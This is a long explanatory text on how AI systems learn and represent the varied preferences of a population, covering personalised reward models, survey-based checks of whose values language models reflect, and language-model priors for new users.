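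Fitting each person separately and then measuring how much the results vary exaggerates how much people differ, because some of the variation is noise in the estimates. If a weight's true variance across the population is 1 and the error in each estimate has a variance of 3, the separate estimates will have a variance of 4. Fitting the population and individual levels together removes most of this exaggeration. In the same example, the best guess for one person lies only a quarter of the way from the population average to that person's own estimate.

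### What shape the population takes

The normal distribution needs few numbers when a builder can list the attributes that matter. For ten attributes, it needs 10 averages and 55 numbers for S. It also provides a full prior for somebody who has not yet chosen anything. Its drawback is that it has only one peak, which makes it a poor fit for preferences like the taste for meat.

A model with a few types, like the time-savers and coffee-drinkers, can represent a divided population. Each type has its own weights, and the model estimates what share of people belong to it. Types are easy to explain, and a builder can inspect every one. But the model gives all members of a type identical preferences, and the builder has to choose the number of types.

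Neither form works easily for a language model's answers, because nobody can list their attributes. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses neural networks to find the relevant differences between people. An encoder reads a few of one person's choices between pairs of answers and produces a normal distribution over a latent code, a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. A reward model then uses the code to score new answers. The researchers train the two networks together to predict the person's other choices, with a penalty for codes that stray from a standard normal distribution, which serves as the population prior. This prior has a single peak, but the reward model can turn nearby codes into very different preferences, so the distribution of preferences across the population can have several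 peaks.

In one test, simulated users judged responses either by helpfulness alone or by honesty alone. A reward model shared by both kinds of user, built on the small language model GPT-2, predicted 50 per cent of choices, while variational preference learning predicted 75 per cent. With four kinds of user, the figures were 53 and 61 per cent. The shared model was bound to do badly because it gives everyone the same ranking, and the researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed. Variational preference learning still did better than the shared model when a quarter of the answers used to identify a user were wrong. In a simulated robot task, choosing the most informative questions halved the number a user had to answer. Poddar and colleagues used no real people, and they name the lack of large, realistic datasets as a key limitation.

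A later paper, *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reports that the reward model can learn to ignore the code, a failure called posterior collapse. The text of the two answers is often enough to predict the popular choice, and noisy feedback makes the code unreliable. The model then predicts the average user's preferences for everyone. To expose the problem, the researchers reversed all of a user's choices, which should change the code a lot but hardly changed it in a collapsed model. Their remedy is to train the encoder to give opposite choices mirror-image codes.

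*VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, adopts this remedy and then adjusts each person's code for 100 more steps while holding the rest of the model fixed. It judges a model by how much its results change when the codes are shuffled among users. Any builder can run this check, and a change near zero means the model is not personalising its results.

The codes also represent uncertainty about each user, which builders do not always use. In its version of the method, *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses only the centre of each user's distribution when evaluating the model, to keep results consistent. Under Russell's second principle, the width of that distribution matters as much as its centre.

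Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, took a simpler approach, low-rank reward modelling. It learns a small set of reward functions from everyone's choices and describes each person by how much weight they give to each function:

```
reward for person i = w_i1 · R_1(answer) + ... + w_iB · R_B(answer)
```

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. For a new person, the program keeps the B functions fixed and fits only the weights. In the experiments, each function was a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for every answer. The method is therefore a restricted form of the two-level model, in which each person's b_i is a blend of B shared sets of weights. The restricted form needs far less data, since an unrestricted S for 4,096 attributes would have about 8.4 million separate entries.

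Bose and colleagues compared the method with a single shared reward model, variational preference learning and PAL. PAL, another method from 2024, places each person among a few prototype users. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly for people not in the training data.

| Test | Examples from each new person | One shared model | Variational preference learning | PAL | Low-rank |
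|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated users with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| 20 paid workers comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 60.0 | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| 643 people rating conversations with chatbots | about 4 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

The test on simulated users favours the low-rank method, because the researchers built each user as a weighted sum of ten reward models, which is the form the method assumes. On the Reddit summaries, the method's lead over PAL is about as large as the variation between repeats of the experiment. The third result, on PRISM, a dataset that covers people in 75 countries, is more impressive, because the method predicted the preferences of new people as accurately as those of people it had trained on. This result also needs an independent repeat, since four comparisons give very little information about a person.

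Low-rank modelling finds the weights that best fit a new person's choices, but it does not estimate how probable other weights are. With very few choices, the best fit can lie at an extreme, as if the person cared about only one of the functions. To get a population prior in the sense used here, a builder would have to add a distribution over the weights, for example by measuring how they vary among the people in the training data. Freedman, who builds on the method, instead allows negative weights, so the model can represent one person disliking what another likes.

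### Groups of users for a robot

Robot makers have a practical reason to group people into types rather than model each person separately. In the United States, a powered exoskeleton for medical use has to go through software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, and few makers could repeat that process for every wearer's own program. For this reason, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) learn a small number of reward models and train one robot controller on each in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*.

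Their method, PREC, first trains a shared encoder on recordings of movement from all users, teaching it to predict how the robot's position and speed will change after each action. This stage uses no preference data, so mistaken ratings cannot affect the encoder. PREC then freezes the encoder and assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's "good" and "bad" labels. It retrains each group's model on its members and repeats both steps. Each user also has 5 per cent of a member's influence on the groups they do not belong to, which steadies the models of groups with few members.

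The 30 users were scripts that scored simulated robots on three qualities, such as steady posture and regular gait, with different weights. Kim and colleagues measured the grouping with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when users in the same group have similar true weights and those weights differ from other users'. With 50 labels per user and five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative scored 0.27, even though the alternative was given the three true qualities and PREC was not. With only two groups, the scores were 0.64 and 0.62, so sorting users and learning rewards together helped mainly when there were more groups.

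The researchers varied the number of labels in one of the four robot tasks. With 10 to 50 labels per user, group controllers satisfied users better on average than one controller for everybody or a separate controller for each user. Separate reward models fitted to so few labels are unstable, and noise makes them worse. With 500 labels per user, separate controllers gave the highest average satisfaction. The single controller did surprisingly well for the least satisfied 30 per cent of users when there were few labels, but much worse as more labels were added from people who disagreed.

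These satisfaction scores measure more than how well a model captures preferences. Kim and Choi (2026) argue in *To Go Far, Go Together* that a controller may learn easily from one user's reward model and hardly at all from another's, even if both are accurate. The grouping scores are clearer evidence about preferences, although real people may not fall into groups as neatly as scripted users with three weights.

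### Corrections, edits, conversation and tidy rooms

Most people will never label 50 clips of a walking robot, but they give other evidence of their preferences without being asked. When someone pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, they choose the new path over the one the robot was taking. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier project that combined many people's corrections to teach a robot one skill, and a 2026 project that trained a shared model of where it is polite for a household robot to park.

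Edits to a draft work in the same way, provided that the choice model includes the effort of editing. Suppose a program drafts an email with a formal greeting. In this invented example, changing the greeting is worth 1 to a user who prefers informal greetings and 0 to a user who is indifferent, and the effort of changing it subtracts 2 for both. Under the exponential rule, the first user edits the greeting 27 per cent of the time and the second 12 per cent. An unedited greeting is therefore weak evidence, since both users usually leave it alone. A model that ignored the effort would predict that the first user edits 73 per cent of the time, and would wrongly treat an unedited greeting as a sign that people like formality. The error becomes visible if the program offers both greetings and users who never edited the formal one choose the informal one.

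In conversation, people can state wants that they have had no chance to act on. Someone who could never afford to move may still say "I'd love to live by the sea." People also have reasons for speaking other than to report what they want, as when a guest praises bad soup to be polite. The choice model for speech therefore has to allow for politeness, for what the speaker thinks the listener already knows, and for the teaching that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe. Poddar and colleagues gathered their evidence from fixed sets of questions and left learning from natural conversation to future work.

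*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes how a robot can infer what people want from the state in which they left a room, without watching them act. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking round it, so the robot can infer that they prefer it intact. For each of many possible preferences, the method calculates how likely a person with that preference would be to leave the room as the robot finds it, by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences of actions that could have led to that state. This requires a model of how actions change the room and an assumption about how long people have been acting in it. The researchers tested the method in small simulated worlds.

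The inference depends on what people could have done. A vase on a shelf that nobody can reach would be intact whether or not anyone cared about it. But where the method works, it recovers the sort of preference that books don't mention, and the same observation in thousands of homes would be evidence about people in general. In one of the simulated tasks in the variational preference learning study, a robot uses similar clues to tidy a kitchen. It has to work out from where things already are whether their owner sorts them by material or by use, and then put a new object in the right place.

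### What people could choose, and who was observed

If roadworks close the fast route, the walker is certain to take the slow one under both explanations, so the probability that he wants coffee stays at 0.20. An observer who has not heard about the roadworks will still calculate 0.61. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model avoids this mistake by removing the objects an agent cannot reach and rescaling the probabilities of the others. On scenes with an unreachable object, it was right for 99.7 per cent of pairs, while the neural networks were right for 74 to 82 per cent. The model needed information about which objects were out of reach, but records of real choices often omit what else was available.

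A limited menu biases a model's estimates of a whole population's preferences in the same direction. If no canteen in a town serves a vegan lunch, vegans who eat there will pick the cheese sandwich, and their choices will look like those of people who enjoy cheese. The model will then overestimate how much people like dairy on average and underestimate how much their tastes differ. The model's builder may discover this only when a canteen adds a vegan dish and it sells far better than the model predicted.

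Missing attributes cause a related error. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that researchers can make a simulated agent try any action, whereas in observational data people's choices are often correlated with unrecorded causes of the outcome. For example, expensive wine is usually better wine. If the records contain prices but not quality, a model fitted to them may wrongly imply that shoppers prefer to pay more. The error usually shows up as a price weight that is close to zero or has the wrong sign. Marketing and transport researchers often avoid the problem by inventing the options and varying price independently of quality, but participants are then spending imaginary money.

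The people who leave records are not a random sample either. Someone watching the pavement outside the café learns nothing about those who drive to work. In their low-rank experiments, Bose and colleagues kept only the 40 Reddit workers who had made at least 50 comparisons, and the 1,286 of about 1,500 PRISM participants who had at least six conversations. These cutoffs make sense for testing a method that needs several choices per person, but the resulting m and S describe people who were willing to keep answering. A builder who knows how common an under-represented group is in the wider population can correct the average by giving its members' choices more weight, but only if the data include enough of them.

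## Checking whose preferences have been learned

A model can predict a population's choices well on average without describing anyone in it. Suppose, for example, that 70 of 100 people always prefer A to B and the other 30 always prefer B. If we pool their answers and fit one score per option with the exponential choice rule, A's score will exceed B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The model will then predict that each person has a mild preference for A and chooses it 70 per cent of the time, when in fact each person has a firm preference and always chooses the same option.

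The pooled answers fit this model perfectly, so collecting more of them won't reveal the error. Asking the same people twice would reveal it, as with the walkers and the café, but builders often can't make this comparison because they pool their raters' answers anonymously.

### What a single score computes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who is answering or what instructions a rater was following. The paper proves that if raters compare every pair of options equally often, a standard reward model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the proportion of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

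The count therefore depends on which other options are compared. Suppose the 100 people also compare two further options, C and D. The 70 who prefer A rank the options A, B, C, D, and the other 30 rank them B, C, D, A. Since 70 people prefer A to each alternative, its count is 0.70. Only 30 people prefer B to A, but all 100 prefer it to C and D, so its count is (0.3 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.77. The reward model will score B above A, although 70 people would choose A from the full list. Those 70 could prevent this by pretending to like B least, which would cut its count to 0.30. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

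Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In the researchers' example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students who are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that showing the information lowers utility by 1 point for each of 80 richer students and raises it by 20 points for each of 20 poorer ones. Average utility then rises by 3.2 points. If the poorer students gain only 2 points each, average utility falls by 0.4. The recorded choices are identical in both cases, so no method can use them to tell the cases apart. The researchers prove that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to recover the ranking of options by average utility. Standard training does recover it when people's disagreements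 have the same size and shape for every option.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a distribution of scores. In one version the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option:

```
P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )
```

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the gap between the means, relative to the combined spread, into a probability. For a single pair, ordinary scores would work just as well. Among the four options, though, A beats B, C and D by the same margin even though everybody prefers B to C and D. A wide distribution for A and narrow ones for the rest can reproduce that pattern, which single scores can't. The normal distribution would still show the split over A as one broad peak, but a second version, which spreads probability over a fixed set of score levels, can show two.

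The researchers tested both versions on a public dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Without giving the model the criterion used for each pair, they measured how much of the variation in scores the answers explained. For the first version, the figure was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture, so the method had detected that information was missing. For the second version, it was 0.53 on the harmlessness data alone and 0.41 on the mixture. Because the same figure of 0.53 came from mixed criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other, a builder should compare a result only with results from the same version on other data.

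The distributions also helped with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of these prompts. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its distribution, using the second version, reduced this to 13 per cent but lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68 to 66 per cent. The method can show that people disagree about an option, but it can't show who disagrees. If the data identify the people, the two-level model can use that information.

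### Who is in the sources

Text gives more weight to people who write a lot and get published. Russell's remark about kings and princes was about the characters in books, but the same doubt applies to the people who write the books. The *Goofus and Gallant* strips record what American adults wanted from children. People who never write appear only in other people's accounts, and a language with few readers online contributes little to a model trained on the web.

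Old books also contain the preferences of people who have died. Freedman imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field of AI had succeeded at once, given the machine the values of their time and put it to use everywhere. Most people would now find its values repressive, and its continued use would have made those values harder to change. She proposes asking new people a small selection of the original questions from time to time. The builder then fits only their weights, as in low-rank modelling. This takes little work, but it cannot add a concern that is missing from all the shared reward functions.

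Researchers check whose preferences a model has learned by comparing what it produces with what people say. Even a full count of authors, languages and dates in the training text would not be enough, because later training can change whose preferences the model reflects.

### The morals people draw from stories

Different readers can learn different things from the same story. From Aesop's fable of the ant that refuses to feed the grasshopper, one reader may learn that hard work pays off and another that those with plenty should share. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) tested whether language models reproduce this variety. They machine-translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country and language, into all 14 languages. Three people per story in each language wrote a moral, for a total of 588. Seven models did the same task after being told to answer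 as a native speaker from the relevant country.

The researchers measured how similar the morals were in meaning. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest models tested though no longer leading ones, wrote morals that were closer to a typical person's than two people's morals were to each other. A model can achieve this by staying near the average, because an average moral is closer to most people's morals than those are to one another. When Wu and Piper compared morals across languages, nearly all the models varied less than people did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. Two small models varied more than people, but their morals were also poorer.

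Despite this sameness, readers consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, including people from their own country, across more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals. Whether readers like a model's output is therefore a poor test of whether it represents them. The models also emphasized widely shared values, such as security and benevolence, more than people did, and power, achievement and pleasure less. Language models assigned these value labels, so this finding is weaker evidence than the comparison of meanings.

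People's morals differed only slightly by culture. Their average similarity was 0.42 across languages and 0.011 higher within a language, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The study used one novel per country and three readers per version, so it could not have measured a small cultural effect precisely. Most of the variety that the models lost was probably among individuals rather than cultures, and a population prior has to represent both.

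### Answers compared with surveys

Surveys give a more direct comparison. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, used the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to people in many countries. Each model read a description of a real respondent, in about 60 words covering age, sex, country, religion and general outlook, and predicted that person's answer. The test had 10,000 predictions on six questions in 12 countries. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions varied as much as the real answers.

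The table follows one model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, through successive stages of training.

| Stage | Exact answers correct | Spread ratio, five Western countries | Spread ratio, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training to follow instructions | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After further training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
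| After further training on the survey | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Learning to follow instructions halved the overall spread of the model's predictions but hardly improved their accuracy. Training on other questions from the same survey then produced the study's most accurate model, but its predictions for Nigerians had only 11 per cent of the real spread. The ten other assistant models that Ziaei tested without survey training also varied less than people, with ratios from 0.58 to 0.87.

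Some of this loss is expected. A perfect forecaster who knew only the description and had to name one answer would keep about 31 per cent of the spread on average, because the description doesn't determine the answer. The model kept well above that level for Western countries, but less for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya. For those three countries, it missed differences that were predictable from the descriptions.

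One question was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The survey-trained model predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. Choosing the model's words more randomly barely changed its predictions. GPT-4o also answered 1 every time, but when Ziaei asked it for a distribution of answers and drew from that, its answers varied and accuracy fell by 12 points. Accuracy can fall like this even when the distribution is right, because a model can score higher by ignoring the minority and always predicting the most common answer. In the group of 100, always guessing A is right 70 per cent of the time, whereas guessing A for a random 70 per cent of people and B for the rest is right only 58 per cent of the time.

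### How training narrows a model

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, deliberately caused the narrowing to see what else changes with it. Post-training is the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The researchers used questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers, which lie at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end and tested it on new questions, including some about work and family, topics left out of the training.

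Researchers measured the model's default preference by asking a question without further guidance and recording which answer the model gave a higher probability. To test steerability, they told the model to follow a stated principle, such as putting personal autonomy first. They counted a question only if the model could follow the principles on both sides. To test recognition, they asked the model which answer expressed a given principle.

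| Llama-3.1 on new questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% |
| Follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% |
| Recognises which answer fits either side | 76% | 11% |

The loss was smaller when the models wrote in their own words. Their agreement with an instruction to take the untrained side fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Brief training on the recognition questions restored both recognition and steerability to over 90 per cent and left most of the default in place. The loss was evidently not permanent, though the similar wording of the recognition and steering questions may have helped the recovery.

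This experiment used completely one-sided training, and commercial assistants learn from a mixture of aims. But a second experiment showed that disagreement among raters doesn't necessarily prevent the collapse. Under the strongest training for reward, models chose the trained side 92 per cent of the time when the simulated raters were unanimous and 93 per cent when a quarter of them dissented. With a 55/45 split, the figure was 70 per cent. The standard method of training for reward, which penalises departures from the original model, tends towards this result:

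```
trained probability ∝ original probability × exp(pressure × score)
```

Suppose the model starts out undecided and A has the lead of 0.85 from the 70/30 group. At a pressure of 1, the model reproduces the split and gives A 70 per cent of the time. At a pressure of 5, it gives A 98.6 per cent of the time, which greatly exaggerates the majority in the data.

This is a serious fault in a population prior, even if the prior represents the majority view correctly. The prior has to capture how much people's preferences vary as well as what is typical, and if it understates the variation, the system will be slow to learn that a particular person is different. A builder who gets first guesses by describing people to a language model also depends on the model's ability to recognise what those people would choose.

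Dierking and colleagues propose a training method in which the developer specifies how often each view should appear, and the model loses reward for departing from those proportions. In preliminary tests, the method moved the mix of views closer to the target, while the model still learned to favour the rewarded side of another dimension. A developer training a prior over human preferences could take the target proportions from a survey.

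### The case for a shared default

Developers deliberately narrow a model's behaviour so that it reliably behaves well. Few people would want a household assistant to condone wife-beating as often as survey respondents do. A default is also useful when the system knows nothing about the user. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products, then changes it on learning that the user is vegan. On many matters, a single answer suits nearly everyone. Ziaei found that models got 88 to 90 per cent of answers right on the survey question with the most agreement, where the lack of variety in their answers did little harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

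The main objection is that somebody has to choose the default, and pooled training hides that choice. Freedman proposes an open vote in which a jury of reward models, each fitted to one person, ranks the candidate answers and a published voting rule picks the winner. People could then inspect the result and argue about the rule or the membership of the jury.

Much of the conflict disappears because a machine can predict a preference without adopting it, as in Russell's example of the bribe-taking official. The prior can include the husband who thinks violence is justified, and the system can still refuse to help him. But if one network both predicts preferences and decides how to act, training its conduct can damage its predictions. It is safer to fit the population model separately and leave it out of the later training. Another option is to use the base model, although Llama's answers varied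 more than people's do, and some of that extra variation may be noise.

### Checks a builder can run

A builder can calculate Ziaei's ratio for each question and each group, using answers drawn from the model's predicted distribution instead of its single best guesses. A ratio well below 1 means the prior is too narrow. A model can have a ratio near 1 and still predict the wrong answers, so the builder should also compare the predicted and actual proportions of people giving each answer. Some of the spread in the survey comes from careless answers, so a model that matches it exactly will slightly exaggerate how much people differ.

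Scoring groups separately can reveal failures that don't show up in an average. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, compared models' predicted distributions with survey answers for 2,420 demographic groups in 59 countries. To measure unevenness, they averaged the scores within each country, then divided the standard deviation of these country scores by their mean. Models were more accurate for people in richer and more technologically advanced countries. Giving a model more information about a group often improved both accuracy and evenness, whereas training it on preferences had no consistent effect on either. Jian and colleagues also report average accuracy, because a model that is equally bad everywhere would count as perfectly even. The builder should also compare the spread group by group, since most models in Ziaei's study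 had similar average errors for Western and other countries but very different spreads.

To find missing views, the builder can list every answer that at least 5 per cent of a group gives in the survey, then pick out those to which the model assigns a probability below 1 per cent (both cutoffs are arbitrary). The builder needs the model's probabilities for this and not only its best guesses, because an answer that is never the best guess may still have a probability of 20 per cent. If the survey covers only moral attitudes, the builder will need another survey about what people want for themselves.

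Survey questions may also mislead the builder. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) warns that a model's questionnaire answers may reflect different values from the text it writes. Dierking and colleagues' models showed this difference when they argued for a side they would not select. The builder should therefore repeat the checks in the format the finished system will use, for example by asking the model to describe what various people would want for dinner and counting how often each kind of meal appears.

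## Making first guesses about a new person

In a cold start, when a new user has not yet chosen anything, a system's predictions about that person come entirely from its prior. A builder who has surveyed other people making the same sort of choice can take the prior from a hierarchical model fitted to their answers. The maker of a new product has no such survey and usually uses an uninformed prior, which centres every preference weight on zero. Under this prior, a traveller is as likely to enjoy a longer journey as to dislike it. Anyone who has read about travel could make a better guess, so several groups have tried using a language model to make the first guess.

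### Turning the value of an hour into a weight

A preference weight has no natural unit, so it is hard for a language model to give a sensible number. Agentic-Priors, a system by Arcanjo and colleagues, has the model estimate amounts of money instead. One of their datasets comes from a survey of Swiss travellers who chose between a train, a car and Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic train. The prompt describes one traveller, such as a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes second class and pays her own fare. The model then estimates how much she would pay to save an hour, and how much extra she would pay for the train or the car over Swissmetro if all three took the same time and cost the same.

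Suppose the answer for the hour is 30 francs (the numbers in this example are invented). The program sets the weight of one franc at −1 and converts the hour into a weight per minute:

```
weight per minute = −(value of an hour) / 60 = −30 / 60 = −0.5
```

These weights have the right ratio but are far too large, since they imply that almost nobody would pay 10 francs extra for an otherwise identical journey. The program therefore rescales them so that a typical difference in price changes an option's score by 1. If the standard deviation of the prices on offer is 40 francs, the weights become −1/40 = −0.025 per franc and −0.5/40 = −0.0125 per minute, so an hour is still worth 30 francs. When two options differ only by an hour, the exponential rule gives the faster one a 68 per cent chance of being chosen.

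So the language model supplies only the ratios between the weights. The builders' rule sets their overall size, which determines how consistently the traveller chooses and is the same for everyone. When the options have no usable prices, the language model rates each feature from −100 to +100 instead.

Finally, the program puts a normal distribution around each weight, with a standard deviation of 1 in the rescaled units. The researchers chose that value using data from 100 Swiss travellers whom they left out of the tests. A Bayesian learner then updates the distribution after each choice, as Robbie did with Harriet's seat.

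### What the guesses are worth

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven public datasets, with 100 test users from each. Six record choices between hypothetical options, and the seventh records real journeys in London. The table shows how often, as a percentage, each prior predicted correctly before seeing any of the user's choices. The last column gives the number of people a builder would have to survey to get a prior with the same log-loss. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose, so lower is better and confident errors raise it most.

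| Choices | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, with personal details | Full survey, with personal details | Equivalent survey size (log-loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 | 10 |
| London journeys | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 | 18 |
| Cars, United States | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 | 7 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 | 6 |
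| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 | 18 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 | 38 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 | 12 |

With personal details, the language model's prior beat the uninformed prior by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gaps slightly overstate its advantage, because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on the Swiss and London data. Priors fitted to the full surveys, of 284 to 1,204 people, did better still, except on the beer data, where the language model's prior matched the survey prior fitted without personal details.

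The equivalent surveys are small because a few people are enough to show roughly what the average person wants. On every dataset, a survey of 25 or more people estimated the average weights about as well as the language model did, or better. Measured by accuracy instead of log-loss, the language model's prior was worth at most about six respondents, except on beer, where it was worth about 65. A builder who can survey a few dozen customers should do so and use the language model only for the first users. The prior may be worth even less for a new product, since these datasets are public and the language model may have been trained on published results from them.

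The figure for Chinese car buyers needs particular care because the prior with personal details had a worse log-loss than the uninformed prior (1.150 against 1.100). It was often confident and wrong, and it counts as worth six people only because models fitted to fewer people were even more overconfident.

Most of the value came from knowledge of the task. On four of the seven datasets, accuracy was lower when the prompt included personal details than when it said only something like "a US car buyer", though only the drop on credit cards was statistically significant. Personal details significantly raised accuracy on Swiss travel, London journeys and beer, where they included habits and possessions, such as holding a rail season ticket, owning a car or usually drinking a certain type of beer.

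The researchers also tried to get the width of the prior from the language model by asking it for a plausible range for each amount. They had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the prior learned from choices as fast as the one with the fixed width, and by then its first guesses were worse. They also asked for every amount eight times and used the spread of the answers as the width. On the Swiss data, that prior predicted 70 per cent of first choices correctly, against 62.5 per cent for the standard version, but after six observed choices its log-loss was worse, at 0.765 against 0.624. It learned little from those choices because the model's eight answers about one described traveller differ much less than real travellers who fit the description, which made the prior too narrow.

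A language model can also predict choices directly from the description and any earlier choices, without the weights. This approach was up to 18 points less accurate than Agentic-Priors and never significantly better. *LLM-PriorCB* divides the work similarly to Agentic-Priors. A language model estimates rewards from text in advance, and a separate statistical rule updates those estimates as real rewards arrive.

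### When a language model's start does harm

In *Jump Start or False Start?*, Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how wrong a language model's guesses can be before a system would do better without them. They used three American surveys, in which people chose between Covid-19 vaccines, applicants for immigration or holiday destinations. A language model first answered up to 10,000 questions of the same kind. The researchers used these answers to train a contextual bandit, a program that picks an option, finds out whether the pick was right and adjusts. They then ran it on the survey respondents' answers.

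On the vaccine survey, starting from 10,000 GPT-4o answers reduced wrong picks by 11.5 per cent. The researchers then reversed a share of those answers at random. The reduction fell to 7.5 per cent with 30 per cent of the answers reversed, and to 3.0 per cent with 40 per cent reversed. Wrong picks rose by 7.8 per cent with half the answers reversed, and by 32 per cent with 70 per cent reversed.

Replacing answers with random ones, instead of reversing them, never did worse than a cold start. Bayley and colleagues treat random replacement as a milder kind of error, but their test also reversed fewer answers. With two options, half the random replacements match the original answer, so replacing 70 per cent, the most they tested, reverses only about 35 per cent. The answers also still helped when about 35 per cent were deliberately reversed.

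When half the answers are reversed, they contain no information about anybody's preferences. They do harm because the bandit still treats them as evidence and assigns high confidence to the conclusion that none of the attributes matters. With 1,000 such answers, wrong picks increased by 3.9 per cent, half the increase with 10,000.

The researchers' theory combines error and confidence in one quantity. For a single weight, it is

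```
prior error = |guessed weight − true weight| × √confidence
```

where confidence is roughly the amount of evidence that the learner assumes the guess rests on. Their analysis favours the language model's start when its prior error is below that of a cold start, which guesses zero with a confidence of 1. Suppose the true weight is 2 and the language model guesses 1.5 (an invented example). The cold start's prior error is 2. If the learner treats the guess as worth 9 observations, its prior error is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the guess should help. If the learner treats the same guess as worth 100 observations, the prior error is 5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a guess that fails it may still help.

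Unaltered answers can be harmful too. On the holiday survey, starting from the Qwen 3 model raised wrong picks by 1.4 to 2.5 per cent, depending on the number of answers, while starting from GPT-4o lowered them by 1.7 to 3.8 per cent. Within each survey, the language models with smaller estimated prior errors helped more. However, the researchers needed the real survey answers to estimate those errors, so a builder has to collect some real choices before running this check. The check also needs repeating when the language model changes, since answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo about nine months older had helped more on all three surveys.

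### Tastes that go together

Agentic-Priors gives each weight a separate uncertainty, so its prior contains no links between tastes. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a system that first learns those links from the complete preferences of earlier users. CAPE predicts how a person would like a chatbot to explain an answer, using up to 15 features such as humour, formal definitions or worked examples. One version uses linear regression to learn how an answer about one feature predicts the others, and another sorts users into types.

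In one example, CAPE first asks two users whether they want a conversational tone. It then asks the user who strongly wants one about humour, and the user who strongly rejects it about formal definitions, which people who dislike a chatty tone tend to want.

The researchers scored the final explanations on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Averaged over four sets of problems, CAPE scored 80.8 after five questions. Explanations based on the average user's preferences, with no questions, scored 75.5. A language model that chose its own questions but had no data on earlier users scored 25.

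Knowing what people in general want therefore accounted for most of the score, as it did for Agentic-Priors, and the links between tastes accounted for most of the rest. The score stayed near the population average without these links, however many questions the system asked. Using the links, the system closed 21 per cent of the gap between the population average and full knowledge with five random questions. Five well-chosen questions closed 24 per cent, so choosing them well saved each user about one question. All the users were simulated and answered consistently, so real people's preferences would probably be harder to infer.

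### Choosing the first questions

The standard way to choose a question is by expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty on average:

```
EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ_y P(y | q) · H(θ | q, y)
```

Here θ stands for the person's preferences, q for the question and y for a possible answer. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for a fair coin toss. The program calculates the entropy left after each possible answer, averages these values, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the result from the current entropy.

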